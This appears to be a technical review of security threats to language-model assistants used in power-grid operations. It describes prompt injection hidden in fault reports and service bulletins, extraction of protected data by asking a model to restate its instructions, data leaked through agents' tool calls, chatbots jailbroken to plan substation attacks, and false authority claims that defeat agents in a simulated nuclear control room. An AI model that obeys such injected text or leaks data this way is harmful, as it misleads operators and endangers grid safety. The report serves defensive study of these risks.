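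| Agent sends a valid command that would overload a line | Unclear (inferred): network security lets it through, but older automatic controllers could also do this | Target, consequence, remedy | Partly |
| False measurements mislead a model | Excluded (inferred): older grid AI had the same weakness | Path, target, consequence, remedy | Yes |
| Tampered model or update | Excluded (inferred): affects all language models | Consequence | Yes |
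| Flood of requests makes an assistant unavailable | Excluded (inferred): ordinary traffic management covers it | Consequence, if operators depend on the assistant | Yes, if they do |

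## Hidden instructions in the reports and documents a model reads

Both approaches treat an instruction hidden in a report or an outage request as a separate grid risk. Li and colleagues call this attack bad data injection. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), an attacker only has to put content where the model will read it, such as in a web page, an email or a database record. The attacker therefore does not have to break into the utility's network.

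### From a written note to a wrong decision

Grid companies take in a lot of text that other people wrote. Customers describe faults on public web forms, contractors fill in the notes on work orders, and field technicians add comments to alarms. Equipment makers write the manuals and service bulletins that staff load into a searchable collection. Anyone can submit a fault report, but an outsider would probably need a technician's login to change a comment on an alarm.

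A hidden instruction has no effect until the model reads it during an ordinary task. The model may read a fault report within seconds. A service bulletin can sit in the document collection for months until someone asks about that type of transformer, and it can then affect every later answer that draws on it. The Center for Internet Security, a US nonprofit, has warned that injections stored in this way can persist across sessions and reach other applications, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*.

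When the task starts, the software joins its own standing instructions to the outside text. Li and colleagues write the result as:

Final Input = System Prompt || Normal Input || Injection

The sign || means that one piece of text follows another. The model may act on the last piece as if the utility had written it. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call this failure instruction boundary collapse in *LLM agents security duality*.

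The operator may see only the model's label or summary. If the label sets the order of the queue, a blackout report that the model has labeled as a thank-you letter goes to the bottom, and the repair crew goes somewhere else. A reviewer who reads only a misleading summary of an outage request might let a line go out of service at the wrong time.

The attacker does not need to see the model's output, because they benefit from what the utility does next. Someone trying to extract confidential data, by contrast, gains nothing until the answer comes back. The attacker can prepare by guessing at the utility's instructions, giving them to a publicly available model and trying different wordings. They can also send the same text to many targets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, one of the company's language models, gives the example of a single email sent to a thousand inboxes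 that affects every assistant that summarizes it. But without seeing the output, the attacker cannot tell which wording failed on the real system, or press the model over several turns as a user could.

False data injection takes much more knowledge of the network than hiding instructions in a report, because the falsified meter readings have to agree with one another. But once the false readings get past state estimation, the error spreads to everything operators calculate from the estimate, including the N-1 check. When a model misreads a report, the measurements remain correct, so an operator who looks at them can still discover the mistake.

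### Li and colleagues' first experiment

Li and colleagues tested the attack on a task for which other researchers had already trained a classifier. The model reads a short news message and decides whether it mentions an incident at a renewable energy facility. A message about a turbine blade that fell on a worker counts, but one about a truck that pushed a utility pole into a restaurant does not. Li and colleagues selected 423 labeled messages from the earlier dataset and gave five models the same short system prompt, which asked for a yes or no followed by a reason.

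The language models correctly sorted between 88.9% and 93.8% of unaltered messages, compared with 88.5% for the purpose-built classifier. They needed only a paragraph of instructions, without anyone having to design and train a new model, which helps explain why utilities find language models attractive for this kind of job.

The researchers then added a short note to the end of every message. The note presented the message as a special case and dictated the answer. One version required "no", which would hide incidents, and another required "yes", which would raise false alarms. A third required the opposite of whatever the model would otherwise have answered.

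With the "no" version, all five models answered "no" every time. They missed all of the roughly 202 true incidents among the 423 messages, so their recall (the share of true incidents found) was zero. Their accuracy was still 52.2%, because about 221 of the messages were not incidents. Random guessing would have given a similar accuracy but found about half of the incidents.

With the "yes" version, every model flagged all 202 incidents (100% recall), but also flagged most of the 221 harmless messages. Gemini 2.0 did best, with an accuracy of 59.3%. It classified about 251 messages correctly, including all 202 incidents and about 49 harmless messages. GPT-4 classified about five harmless messages correctly.

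The table converts the published percentages into approximate counts. Each cell gives the number of missed incidents out of 202, followed by the number of false alarms out of 221.

| Model | Unaltered messages | "No" note | "Yes" note | "Opposite" note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 21 / 25 | 202 / 0 | 0 / 221 | 118 / 163 |
| GPT-4 | 14 / 12 | 202 / 0 | 0 / 216 | 18 / 221 |
| Llama 3 | 15 / 32 | 202 / 0 | 0 / 221 | 67 / 213 |
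| Gemini 2.0 | 33 / 9 | 202 / 0 | 0 / 172 | 110 / 169 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 / 17 | 202 / 0 | 0 / 220 | 55 / 220 |

GPT-4 was the most accurate model on unaltered messages but did no better than the others against the "no" note. The "opposite" note lowered its accuracy from 93.8% to 43.4%, whereas reversing every answer would have lowered it to 6.2%. GPT-4 flagged all 221 harmless messages as incidents and still reported 184 of the 202 real incidents, so it mostly answered "yes". This may be because a model has to work out an answer before reversing it, and the required format put the answer before the reasoning.

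The experiment covers a single classification task, with one wording for each attack and no defenses. Newer models have since replaced all five models tested. The results from the 423 messages show that the wording worked reliably on many different reports, but they are little evidence of how well other wordings would work.

The researchers also altered every message, whereas a real attacker would probably control only a few. If forty households report the same blackout and one report contains an injection, the other thirty-nine still get through. Someone who wants to raise a false alarm can lie about a blackout without using an injection. The attack is therefore most useful when only one document describes an event, such as a planned outage, and someone other than the document's author makes the decision.

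### False claims that do not look like instructions

*Beyond Instruction Override*, by Zhang, Bertran and colleagues at Amazon (2026), distinguishes an injection from a lie by the authority of the source. Text from outside is an injection if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no right to make, even if it contains no command. In the paper's running example, a buyer asks for a refund of $1,074.99 when the order record allows only $899.99. The buyer might demand the higher sum, cite an invented policy or falsely state that the higher sum has already been authorized.

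The equivalent on a grid would be a contractor's note falsely stating that a neighboring line is back in service. The contractor is entitled to say what work the equipment needs, but not to report the condition of the rest of the network. The note looks ordinary and contains nothing resembling an instruction to a computer.

Zhang, Bertran and colleagues wrote 90 cases of this kind, set in an office, a software project and an online marketplace, and tested them on five models. With no defense, the attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time on average, ranging from 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for DeepSeek V3.1. Direct demands succeeded in 15.0% of attempts, false statements about the current situation in 18.6%, and invented rules in 21.2%. The models were less likely to point out manipulation when the text contained a false statement than when it contained a direct demand.

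None of the cases involved a grid, and all five models are older than the best ones now available. But the design resembles a misread outage request more closely than most injection tests do, because the attacker distorts a task the model was already doing. A utility that tests its assistant only with obvious commands could easily overestimate how safe the assistant is.

### How well current models resist injection

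Developers now train their models to ignore instructions in outside text, and the best models have become much better at this. Gray Swan, a security company, maintains a benchmark of attacks that people devised in public competitions. Anthropic reports results on 1,804 of these attacks across 37 scenarios. A single attempt against Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others.

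OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, reports 8.5% for Astra on a nearly identical set of attacks, also with 15 attempts. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was at 27.0%. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, so about one in 480 succeeded.

OpenAI's internal figure needs some caution. The attacks come from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI built to find weaknesses in its other models. OpenAI also used GPT-Red to write injections for training GPT-5.6 and continued this approach with Astra, so the test partly measures resistance to an attacker the models were trained against. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, where the user types the instruction, but on 3.77% of the indirect ones.

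Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and its system card also reports a much harder test. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Fable 5.1, 56.87% of the attempts succeeded. A filter that checks incoming text before the model acts on it reduced this to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this attacker much stronger than a real one, who would know the target less well and would risk being noticed. An outsider who sends fault reports and never sees the results is certainly in a weaker position than the automated attacker.

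All the successful attacks without the filter came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which receives requests from Fable 5.1 when Fable's safeguards detect possible hacking material. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This could matter to a utility, because a document about relay settings or a flaw in SCADA software might also cause a request to be passed to the older model. Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, still passes such requests to Opus 4.8 but blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

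These results suggest that the crude notes in Li and colleagues' experiment would rarely work on the best models today, but they do not give a failure rate for grid use. Gray Swan's scenarios count harmful actions such as stealing data, destroying files or moving money, and do not cover mislabelling a blackout report. Grid tools that run on the operator's or supplier's own machines may also use a smaller open model, like the one in eGridGPT's worked example, without the filters that a large provider adds. A utility would have to test the model it uses with its own kinds of documents.

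### A question about present load, answered with past load

An operator can also receive a wrong answer when every document is genuine, if someone alters the question or the answer in transit. Ruan and colleagues call this semantic divergence. They expect attackers to have an opportunity because staff in different departments could query a shared model through many terminals, some of which might be exposed.

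Suppose an operator asks for the current load, which is 31,000 megawatts, and the model gives last Tuesday's figure of 27,000. That figure is real and within the normal range, so it would not look wrong. An operator who relied on it would underestimate demand by 4,000 megawatts, the output of several large power plants. Most control rooms display current load continuously, so an operator would probably notice the difference. The attack is more dangerous for quantities people rarely check, such as the load on one transformer at a particular hour.

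Bad data injection could have the same effect if a retrieved document led the model to request the wrong period from a database. So could an ordinary mistake by the model. As a simple protection against both, the software can display the time stamp and the exact query, taken directly from the database, next to the answer. The operator can then see that the figure is a week old. This does not help if the attacker can rewrite everything on its way to the screen, which encryption and authentication are meant to prevent.

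### Keeping outside text separate

The simplest way to separate sources is to put markers around outside text to distinguish it from the utility's instructions. In tests by Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, this reduced the average success rate of attacks only from 17.0% to 15.6%. Repeating the user's request after each piece of outside text lowered it to 10.4%. Both methods still depend on the model not following instructions in the outside text.

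A model can also detect and remove suspicious passages first. This reduced the average attack success rate to 6.6%, and the agents still completed 98.0% of their ordinary tasks. Direct demands succeeded 2.4% of the time, compared with 12.1% for false statements about the current situation, which the detector often left in place because they look like ordinary information. The detector also removed legitimate material in 1.1% to 4.8% of runs. If that rate carried over to the 500 or so requests that CAISO's Genie reviews each night, between 6 and 24 would lose text that a reviewer might need.

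CaMeL, the strictest method in the comparison, tracks where each value came from and accepts important values, such as a payment amount, only from trusted sources. With CaMeL, attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time, but the agents completed only 13.3% of their ordinary tasks, compared with 95.3% without a defense. Few organizations would therefore accept it in that form.

Grid operators may be able to use the same idea more easily, because much of their paperwork already has fixed fields. An outage request could supply the equipment and dates, while the risk assessment would come only from the operator's own network calculations, regardless of what a contractor wrote in the notes. The contractor could still enter the wrong equipment or dates, but utilities already have procedures for ordinary false statements. Free-form notes would remain a problem when they contain important information that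 no field covers.

### Restricting the answer

A utility can also restrict the model's output. If software accepts only "yes" or "no" and rejects everything else, a successful injection cannot reveal confidential data in the answer or request a tool. This is worth doing because it limits the damage, but the answer can still be wrong. Li and colleagues' system prompt asked for a yes or a no, and their attacks worked by getting the model to choose the wrong one.

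Longer forms have the same limitation, even when no one is attacking. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) includes a test in which a model had to calculate four properties of a small group of electrical loads and return them in four fields. It filled in all four and got one wrong. It gave the reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work, as 100 var. The model's own figures for active power (P, 900 watts) and apparent power (S, 913.2 volt-amperes) imply a different value:

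Q = √(S² − P²) = √(913.2² − 900²) ≈ 154.7 var

This answer would have passed a format check, but one line of arithmetic shows that it is wrong. The software can check numbers this way automatically. It is harder to check whether a paragraph describes an emergency, because no formula connects the words to the right label.

### Checking a report against outage data

A utility can often compare a report with its own measurements. If a customer reports that a street has no power, the software can query the smart meters on that street and check the breaker that feeds it. If the meters do not respond and the breaker is open, the street belongs on the outage list, whatever label the model gave the report. If the meters respond normally, the report can be held until someone reviews it. An attacker would then have to falsify the measurements as well as the text, which is much harder to do from outside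 the utility.

The check is weakest for hazards that don't interrupt supply. A leaning pole, a noisy turbine or a damaged wire still carrying current may not appear in outage data, and a written report might be the only warning. Meters can also stop sending data when a storm damages their communication network, which is when the most reports arrive.

For those cases, someone has to read at least some of the original messages. Reading all of them would remove the reason for having the model, but a utility could have staff reread a random sample of the reports that the model dismissed. If they reread 5% of those reports, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of 60 altered reports (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), but only a 5% chance of finding the altered report if there were just one. A utility could reduce the risk of missing a single altered report by also using an ordinary text search,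 which does not follow instructions, to send a person every report that contains words such as "wire down" or "sparks".

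## Leakage of grid data through a model's answers

Anyone who can question a grid assistant and read its answers can try to extract data from it, whether they are an employee, a contractor or an outsider with a stolen login. An attacker who hides an instruction in a report, by contrast, usually never sees the model's output. The data a user can extract depends on what the utility lets the assistant read.

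### What a grid assistant may hold

An assistant is useful because it draws on documents and measurements that a utility would not publish. These materials differ in who could misuse them and how long they could be misused.

| Data | Contents | Who could misuse it | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network model | Which lines join which busbars, with their electrical properties and limits | Someone choosing a target for sabotage or preparing false measurements | Years |
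| Equipment settings | Currents at which relays trip, software versions, network addresses | An intruder who has already reached the OT network | Until engineers change them |
| Operating procedures | Order of restoring service, checks before switching | Someone impersonating a field crew or a neighboring control room | Until the next revision |
| Current operating data | Flows, voltages, planned outages | Someone preparing false measurements, or a power trader | Minutes for a voltage, weeks for a planned outage |
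| Customers' meter readings | Each household's consumption, often every 15 minutes | A burglar, a stalker or a former partner | Years, as a record of habits |

Leaked grid data can benefit a trader who has no interest in damaging anything. If an assistant reveals that a major line will be out next week and the grid operator has not yet published the outage, the trader can buy power where the price is about to rise.

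Most of this information is already stored on a utility's network, and employees could misuse it before language models existed, but they had to know which of several thousand files to open. An assistant finds the relevant passages for them and can combine facts from many documents into one answer.

### Why operating data differs from personal data

Ruan and colleagues are concerned about leaked operating data because it helps with a further attack, on the grid itself. An ordinary privacy breach, by contrast, harms the people whose data leaked. The company can warn them, and a bank can cancel their cards.

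A leak of grid data could help an attacker carry out false data injection by supplying the knowledge needed to make the falsified readings agree with one another. For example, to make a line appear to carry 100 megawatts less than it does, an attacker has to know roughly what the readings on neighboring lines are and adjust them to match. Researchers usually assume that the attacker already has at least part of this knowledge, which is one reason to doubt that the attack is practical without a leak.

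Besides knowledge, this attacker needs the ability to change the readings, which an assistant's answers cannot provide. An attacker who controlled the whole measurement network could read the flows directly and would learn little from the assistant. The leak helps most when an attacker has broken into one or two substations and can see only the readings there.

A leaked network model is especially hard to remedy, because a utility can't replace its transmission lines the way it replaces a password. Someone who has the model may also be able to calculate many flows from a few current readings, so a leak of both is worse than the two leaks separately.

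### Li and colleagues' second experiment

Li and colleagues tested domain knowledge extraction on a simulated control-center assistant. They put rows of data from the US Energy Information Administration's monthly survey of electric utilities into the system prompt and instructed the model to give users only statistical summaries. Each row contained a month, a utility's name, number and state, and how many of its meters only send readings automatically and how many belong to an advanced metering system. The rows contained no data on any household's consumption.

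The researchers first asked directly for all the data. They ran 100 tests on each of the five models from their first experiment, using different rows each time, and the models always refused. In a sample refusal in the paper, the model named three of the columns it would not release, which revealed part of what the prompt contained.

They then reworded the request. In the published example, they asked the model to restate its starting instructions in a format that programmers use, without asking for a copy of the data. All five models disclosed all the data in all 100 tests.

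A result of 100 out of 100 is unlikely to be due to luck. If the request had worked only 97% of the time against a given model, the probability of 100 successes in a row would have been 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. The result applies only to requests and data like those in the test. The models had apparently learned to refuse questions that looked like demands for data, but not the same demands in another form.

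The experiment exposed no confidential data, because the Energy Information Administration publishes these figures. It did not test whether a model would be less likely to disclose relay settings than public meter counts. All five models are also old now, and a current one might well refuse a prompt with this wording.

The more important limitation is that only the prompt protected the data. No software checked the user's permissions or inspected the answer before the user received it. In the published example, a program that compared the answer with the stored rows would have found exact copies, though it could miss a paraphrase. The experiment therefore measures how well an instruction protects data, whereas a utility can also use software checks.

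### Why an instruction is not access control

Access control software checks who is asking before it releases data. When a model is only instructed to withhold data, that data is already in its input when the user types a question. The model's answer depends on both the instruction and the user's words, so the outcome can change with the wording, as it did for Li and colleagues.

Suppose a utility keeps five records about Elm Street, a local line that lost power last night, and gives three groups of staff different rights to read them:

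| Record | Customer service | Control room | Protection engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public outage notice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Log of breaker and relay operations | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relay settings | No | No | Yes |
| Restoration procedure | No | Yes | No |
| Customers' meter readings | Yes | No | No |

A customer service worker asks the assistant why Elm Street lost power. The software identifies the worker from the login, removes the three records that customer service may not read, and searches the other two. It passes the outage notice to the model, which answers that a fault interrupted supply from 1:10 to 2:40 a.m. If the worker then asks for the relay settings, the model might invent a setting, but it cannot reveal the real ones, however the question is worded, because it never received them.

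A control-room operator who asks the same question gets a fuller answer because the software can also pass the log to the model. The model is the same in both cases and needs no instructions to keep data secret.

Access controls fail if the software relies on users' own claims about who they are. Typing "I am a protection engineer" should not change what a user can see. The search also has to run with the user's access rights, because an assistant's own account can often read everything. Saved answers need the same check, or the software might show customer service staff an answer it had stored for an engineer.

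Users of Li and colleagues' assistant could see totals but not the rows behind them. A database can enforce this by calculating the total itself and passing the model only the result. But totals can still reveal one home's electricity use. If 12 homes used 9.6 kilowatt-hours overnight, and the same homes without number 7 used 9.5, then number 7 used 0.1 and its occupants are probably away. A rule that every total must cover at least ten homes would allow both totals. The utility could prevent the subtraction by offering totals only for fixed groups, such as whole streets.

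Filtering by user requires someone to label the records correctly. A maintenance report open to the whole company may have relay settings in an appendix. An attacker with an engineer's stolen login can still retrieve everything the engineer is allowed to read. Limiting how many records a user can retrieve in a day would slow the attacker down, and logging retrievals would let the operator see afterwards what the attacker took.

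### Leakage through tool calls

An agent can also disclose data without showing it to the user. When it calls an outside service, it writes the request itself and may include more data than the service needs.

Suppose an agent asks a transformer manufacturer's diagnostic service about a fault. The service needs the transformer's type, oil temperature and fault code, but the agent's input also contains the substation's name, its relay settings and the load it serves. If a service bulletin falsely states that the manufacturer requires full site details, the agent may put all of this in the request form's notes field. The operator's screen might show only that the agent requested a diagnosis.

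Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, tested this behavior with invented consumer profiles, each giving a person's age, gender, income bracket and occupation. The agent had to prepare a request for a neutral product offer. The researchers counted any of those facts in the request as a leak, although the prompts varied in how clearly they forbade sending them, and in a quarter of the sessions the prompt had no such rule. In most sessions, a memo from an untrusted source said that the facts were required. Some versions of the memo applied more pressure than others. One said that the product could not launch without the facts, and the strongest invoked a compliance manager's authority to override other instructions.

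They define a violation by three conditions:

Violation = present(d) ∧ generated(d, f) ∧ ¬allow(s, d, p, r, f)

A leak occurs when the model writes data from its input into a field of a request and the policy does not allow that. Whether the policy allows it depends on the data's source, the purpose and the recipient. The model may therefore be entitled to read the data and still break the policy by sending it.

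Five models, two from DeepSeek and three from Anthropic, each went through 24 sessions. At least one forbidden fact appeared in the request in 60 of the 120 sessions, and on average those 60 requests contained 3.25 of the four facts. Stricter rules helped:

| Rule in the prompt | Sessions that leaked, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| A general rule to share as little as possible | 18 |
| A ban on sending the four facts without authorization | 14 |
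| The ban, tied to purpose and recipient and placed above any memo | 8 |

The first row is weak evidence of disobedience, because the prompts in those sessions contained no rule. The prompts in the other 90 sessions contained one, and the models leaked data in 40 of them. Under the strictest rule, neither DeepSeek model leaked data, while the Anthropic models did in 8 of 18 sessions.

Dong and colleagues warn against ranking the models on so few sessions. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, 5 of 24, but only 14 of those responses contained a request that the scoring program could read. Among those 14, the rate was 36%.

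The researchers captured the requests on their own machine before anything was sent, so they measured what the models wrote, not what an outside company received. The profiles also resemble a shop's data more than a grid's. But the failure depends little on the subject, and grid documents present many opportunities for it because manufacturers and regulators often require technical details.

Reading the agent's explanations would not have reliably caught the leaks. The DeepSeek models leaked data in 26 sessions, and the accompanying text never matched the researchers' patterns for a model that mentions a ban and then makes an exception. Dong and colleagues instead propose a program that checks each field against the purpose and recipient before the request leaves. For the transformer, it would pass the three necessary values and delete the rest. Such filtering is easier on a grid than in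 an office because most requests to a diagnostic or weather service need only a few known values.

### What North American rules require

Two of the NERC CIP standards deal directly with sensitive information. CIP-011 requires a utility to have a method for identifying Bulk Electric System (BES) Cyber System Information and to protect it wherever the utility stores, sends or uses it. CIP-004 requires the utility to authorize each person's access to this information according to need, check at least every 15 months that the person still needs it, and remove access by the end of the day after the person leaves. These duties apply to the larger control centers, substations and power plants, which the standards class as medium or high impact.

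CIP-004 is written around access by individual people, which an assistant complicates. If the assistant's account can read a protected folder and the assistant does not filter by user, everyone who can question it can in effect read the folder. A utility would have to authorize all of them or block the assistant from the folder.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US regulator that approves and enforces these standards, has begun to look at such tools. In October 2026 it announced a staff report on lessons from that year's CIP audits. One of the three lessons concerns access to control systems and protected information through AI tools, according to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*. The auditors found these tools increasingly embedded in networks that the standards cover. Utilities generally had the tools under control but handled their access differently. The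 staff linked the lesson to the parts of CIP-004 on granting and revoking access and protecting information.

Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* reports that FERC uses the term "super intelligence tools" for ordinary products such as ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot. It adds that FERC staff also raised points to consider under CIP-011 and under the standards for network boundaries, system security and suppliers. FERC's report creates no new standard. The audits are confidential and covered only several companies, so "generally controlled" is encouraging but can't be used to calculate a rate.

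Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that sells advice on these rules, points out that an approval can go out of date when someone connects a tool to a new data source. It suggests that utilities keep records of each tool's permissions, data flows and allowed destinations. The list of destinations would also limit leakage through tool calls.

The standards protect BES Cyber System Information, which is information about the control computers that could help someone break into them, such as security procedures or a collection of network addresses. This may not include the electrical network model and the flows on its lines, which Ruan and colleagues' attacker needs. Detailed engineering information of this kind usually falls under a separate category, critical energy infrastructure information. FERC's rules for that category mainly cover material that companies submit to the commission. For other material,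 utilities rely largely on nondisclosure agreements. In June, ISO New England (2026) published a joint petition for FERC to improve the protections.

Household meter readings fall under state jurisdiction. As of August 2026, no state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations, and only Arizona's had opened an inquiry, according to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026). New York issued an order in September that requires utilities to report what AI they use, but it does not limit what an assistant may read.

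### Local or cloud hosting

A utility that runs a model on its own machines avoids the risk that an outside provider's staff will read grid data, that the provider will keep it in logs, or that someone will break into the provider's systems. Local hosting does not stop a user from extracting data through the model's answers. In their experiment, Li and colleagues ran their own copy of Llama 3, a model anyone can download, on rented machines. It disclosed the data as readily as the models they reached through OpenAI's and Google's services.

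The versions of the security standards CIP-004 and CIP-011 in force since 2024 let a utility keep protected information with a cloud provider if the utility can control who can obtain and use it. Encryption largely meets this condition for stored files, because the provider's staff can't read them without the utility's key. But a language model normally has to work on readable text, so the provider's machines must decrypt whatever goes into the prompt. The utility then has to know who at the provider could see that text and how long the provider keeps it.

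Compliance is harder to show when the control systems themselves are in the cloud. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025) covers the previous year's audits and lists cloud services among the compliance risks. Industrial Defender's *FERC's 2025 Lessons Learned* quotes the staff's caution that a utility with control systems in the cloud is unlikely to be able to show compliance. The staff are more pessimistic than the PNNL researchers who pointed to compliant designs. According to a notice in FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025), the staff's view does not bind the commission, but few utilities would want to test it during an audit.

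In March 2026 FERC approved 11 updated CIP standards that allow virtualization, which lets several separate systems share the same physical computers, according to T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid*. This should make it easier for utilities to run a model in their own data centers, though it does not open control rooms to public clouds.

The main argument for using cloud models is their quality. The strongest models are available only through their developers' services or large cloud companies, and the best downloadable ones are some months behind. A utility's own computers may only be able to run a model smaller than those. A smaller model may be good enough for summarizing procedures or finding alarms, and the utility can then keep its network model and equipment settings in-house with little loss of quality. It could still use a cloud model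 for work that involves no sensitive data, such as explaining a published standard. Separate software would have to route each question, because an engineer in a hurry may paste a relay setting into the cloud model by mistake.

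## Jailbreaks and sustained pressure on operator assistants

Someone who can question a grid assistant may want it not only to reveal data but also to do something its rules forbid. Getting it to do so is commonly called a jailbreak. The term covers two risks. Someone might get a public chatbot to help plan an attack on the grid, which could happen even if no utility had ever used a language model. If a utility has deployed its own assistant, someone might also talk that assistant out of its operating limits, such as a rule against closing a breaker while a crew is working on the line.

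The assistant's operating limits usually come from the utility, not the model's developer, so getting the assistant to break one is a jailbreak only in a loose sense. The attacker may be an authorized user or someone who can only get messages to the assistant. In the second case, the attack is also a prompt injection. Either way, the attacker gets some response and can try again.

### Planning an attack with a public chatbot

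In spring 2026, GAO investigators tested whether the four most used public chatbots (Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini) would help someone plan an attack. They randomly assigned two chatbots to an electricity grid scenario and the other two to an explosives scenario. According to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), both chatbots in the grid scenario suggested specific substations and a method of attack, each in less than 12 hours. All four platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques. GAO withheld the prompts and did not reveal which chatbot gave which answers.

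One company told GAO that about a third of more than 300 prompts got harmless answers and another third were refused, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Most attempts therefore failed, but the investigators needed only a few successes.

GAO consulted experts and judged the plans largely viable. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together. The plans contained some errors, with roads in the wrong place in one case and high walls that the chatbot had overlooked in another, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026).

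Anthropic objected that GAO had not measured how far someone could get without a chatbot. This gap is serious because substations are large, visible and marked on public maps. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the test covered one point in time and had too few trials to compare the platforms. OpenAI retested the prompts behind three responses that it considered breaches of its policies, and a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refused those prompts. That is an improvement, though a determined attacker would try other wordings.

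A utility cannot reduce this risk by configuring its own assistant. It has to rely on the chatbots' developers and on the physical security that substations need anyway, such as walls, cameras and spare transformers. The attack, its consequences and the remedies would be the same if no one used a model to operate a grid, so this is misuse of a general model even though the target is a substation.

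### A simulated control room under attack

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studies pressure on deployed assistants in a simulated nuclear power plant run by five agents. Within each run, the same language model plays all five. A senior reactor operator has final command, two operators control the reactor and turbine sides, a field operator handles minor actions, and a safety advisor reviews decisions.

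The simulator tracks six critical safety functions, which include controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat from the core and containing radioactive material. Each function is intact, degraded or lost, and the run ends as soon as any of them is lost.

Attackers can reach the agents through four channels, all of which have likely counterparts on a grid:

| Sender | Messages in the simulator | Possible counterpart on a grid |
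|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Regulatory notices, public inquiries, work requests | An outage request from another company |
| Someone posing as an insider | Messages from supposed managers or maintenance staff | A message that claims to come from the shift supervisor |
| Compromised supplier | Vendor advisories, drafts of revised procedures | A relay manufacturer's service bulletin |
| Compromised software agent | Results that operators may consult | A forecast from another agent |

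An attacker can send up to ten messages in a session. After each one, they learn whether a defense blocked it, which agents reacted and whether it affected a safety function. They can use this feedback to escalate gradually from harmless requests or to change their story when a message fails.

Ordinary software, not the agents, determines how much authority an action needs, based on the type of action, the equipment and the condition of the plant. Minor actions take effect at once, while larger ones need approval from a program that stands in for a human supervisor. The software always rejects certain actions, such as disabling a safety system.

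### Why a physical outcome is the better measure

Most jailbreak studies use another language model to judge whether a response is harmful, and these judges can be badly wrong. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Yang Gao, 2026) compared automated judges with human ratings of 596 responses. Three general-purpose models used as judges flagged between 6% and 65% of the responses that people had rated as harmful. The same attack could therefore seem about ten times as successful with one judge as with another.

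Automated judges also label harmless responses as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human ratings of 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, and the raters considered only 1,437 of them harmful. On a balanced selection of these responses, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The raters counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked.

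Lee and colleagues avoid these problems by counting an attack as successful only if the plant loses a safety function, however alarming the reply sounds. Even a calm, professional order counts if it stops the core from cooling. The log also shows which message caused the loss.

This measure is only as accurate as the simulator, and it leaves out near misses in which a safety function was degraded but not lost. A grid version would have an advantage because power-flow programs are mature. After each action, the program could count overloaded lines, voltages outside their limits and megawatts of disconnected load, so a test could record how much harm an attack did as well as whether it succeeded.

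### What the attacks achieved

Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded attack sessions against four models. They also had an attacking model write new messages against two of them, in about 574 sessions each.

| Model | Recorded attacks that succeeded | New attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17 of 149 (11.4%) | 23.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 of 149 (8.7%) | 37.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18 of 149 (12.1%) | Not tested |
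| Qwen3.5 35B | 17 of 149 (11.4%) | Not tested |

Claude Haiku 4.5 did best against the recorded attacks and worst against the new ones. The two columns are not directly comparable, because the recorded sessions are a filtered selection. But the recorded messages are fixed, while a real attacker would adapt to the model's replies, so the range of 8.7% to 12.1% probably understates how vulnerable these models are.

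Among the new attacks, false claims of authority succeeded 37.8% of the time against GPT-5.4 mini and 54.2% against Haiku. Attempts to extract hidden instructions succeeded only 9.0% and 10.6% of the time, respectively, so a model that rarely reveals its hidden instructions may still obey someone who pretends to be the plant manager.

Of the 149 recorded sessions, 50 defeated at least one model and none defeated all four. Chance alone would produce much the same pattern, so it does little to support Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the models have largely separate weaknesses. If each model had failed on random sessions at its own overall rate, about 55 sessions would have defeated at least one model, and the chance of any session defeating all four would have been 2%. A panel of different models that acts only when all agree could still be useful, since random failures rarely coincide.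 But it would be slower in an emergency, and an attacker who knew about it would look for messages that worked on every model.

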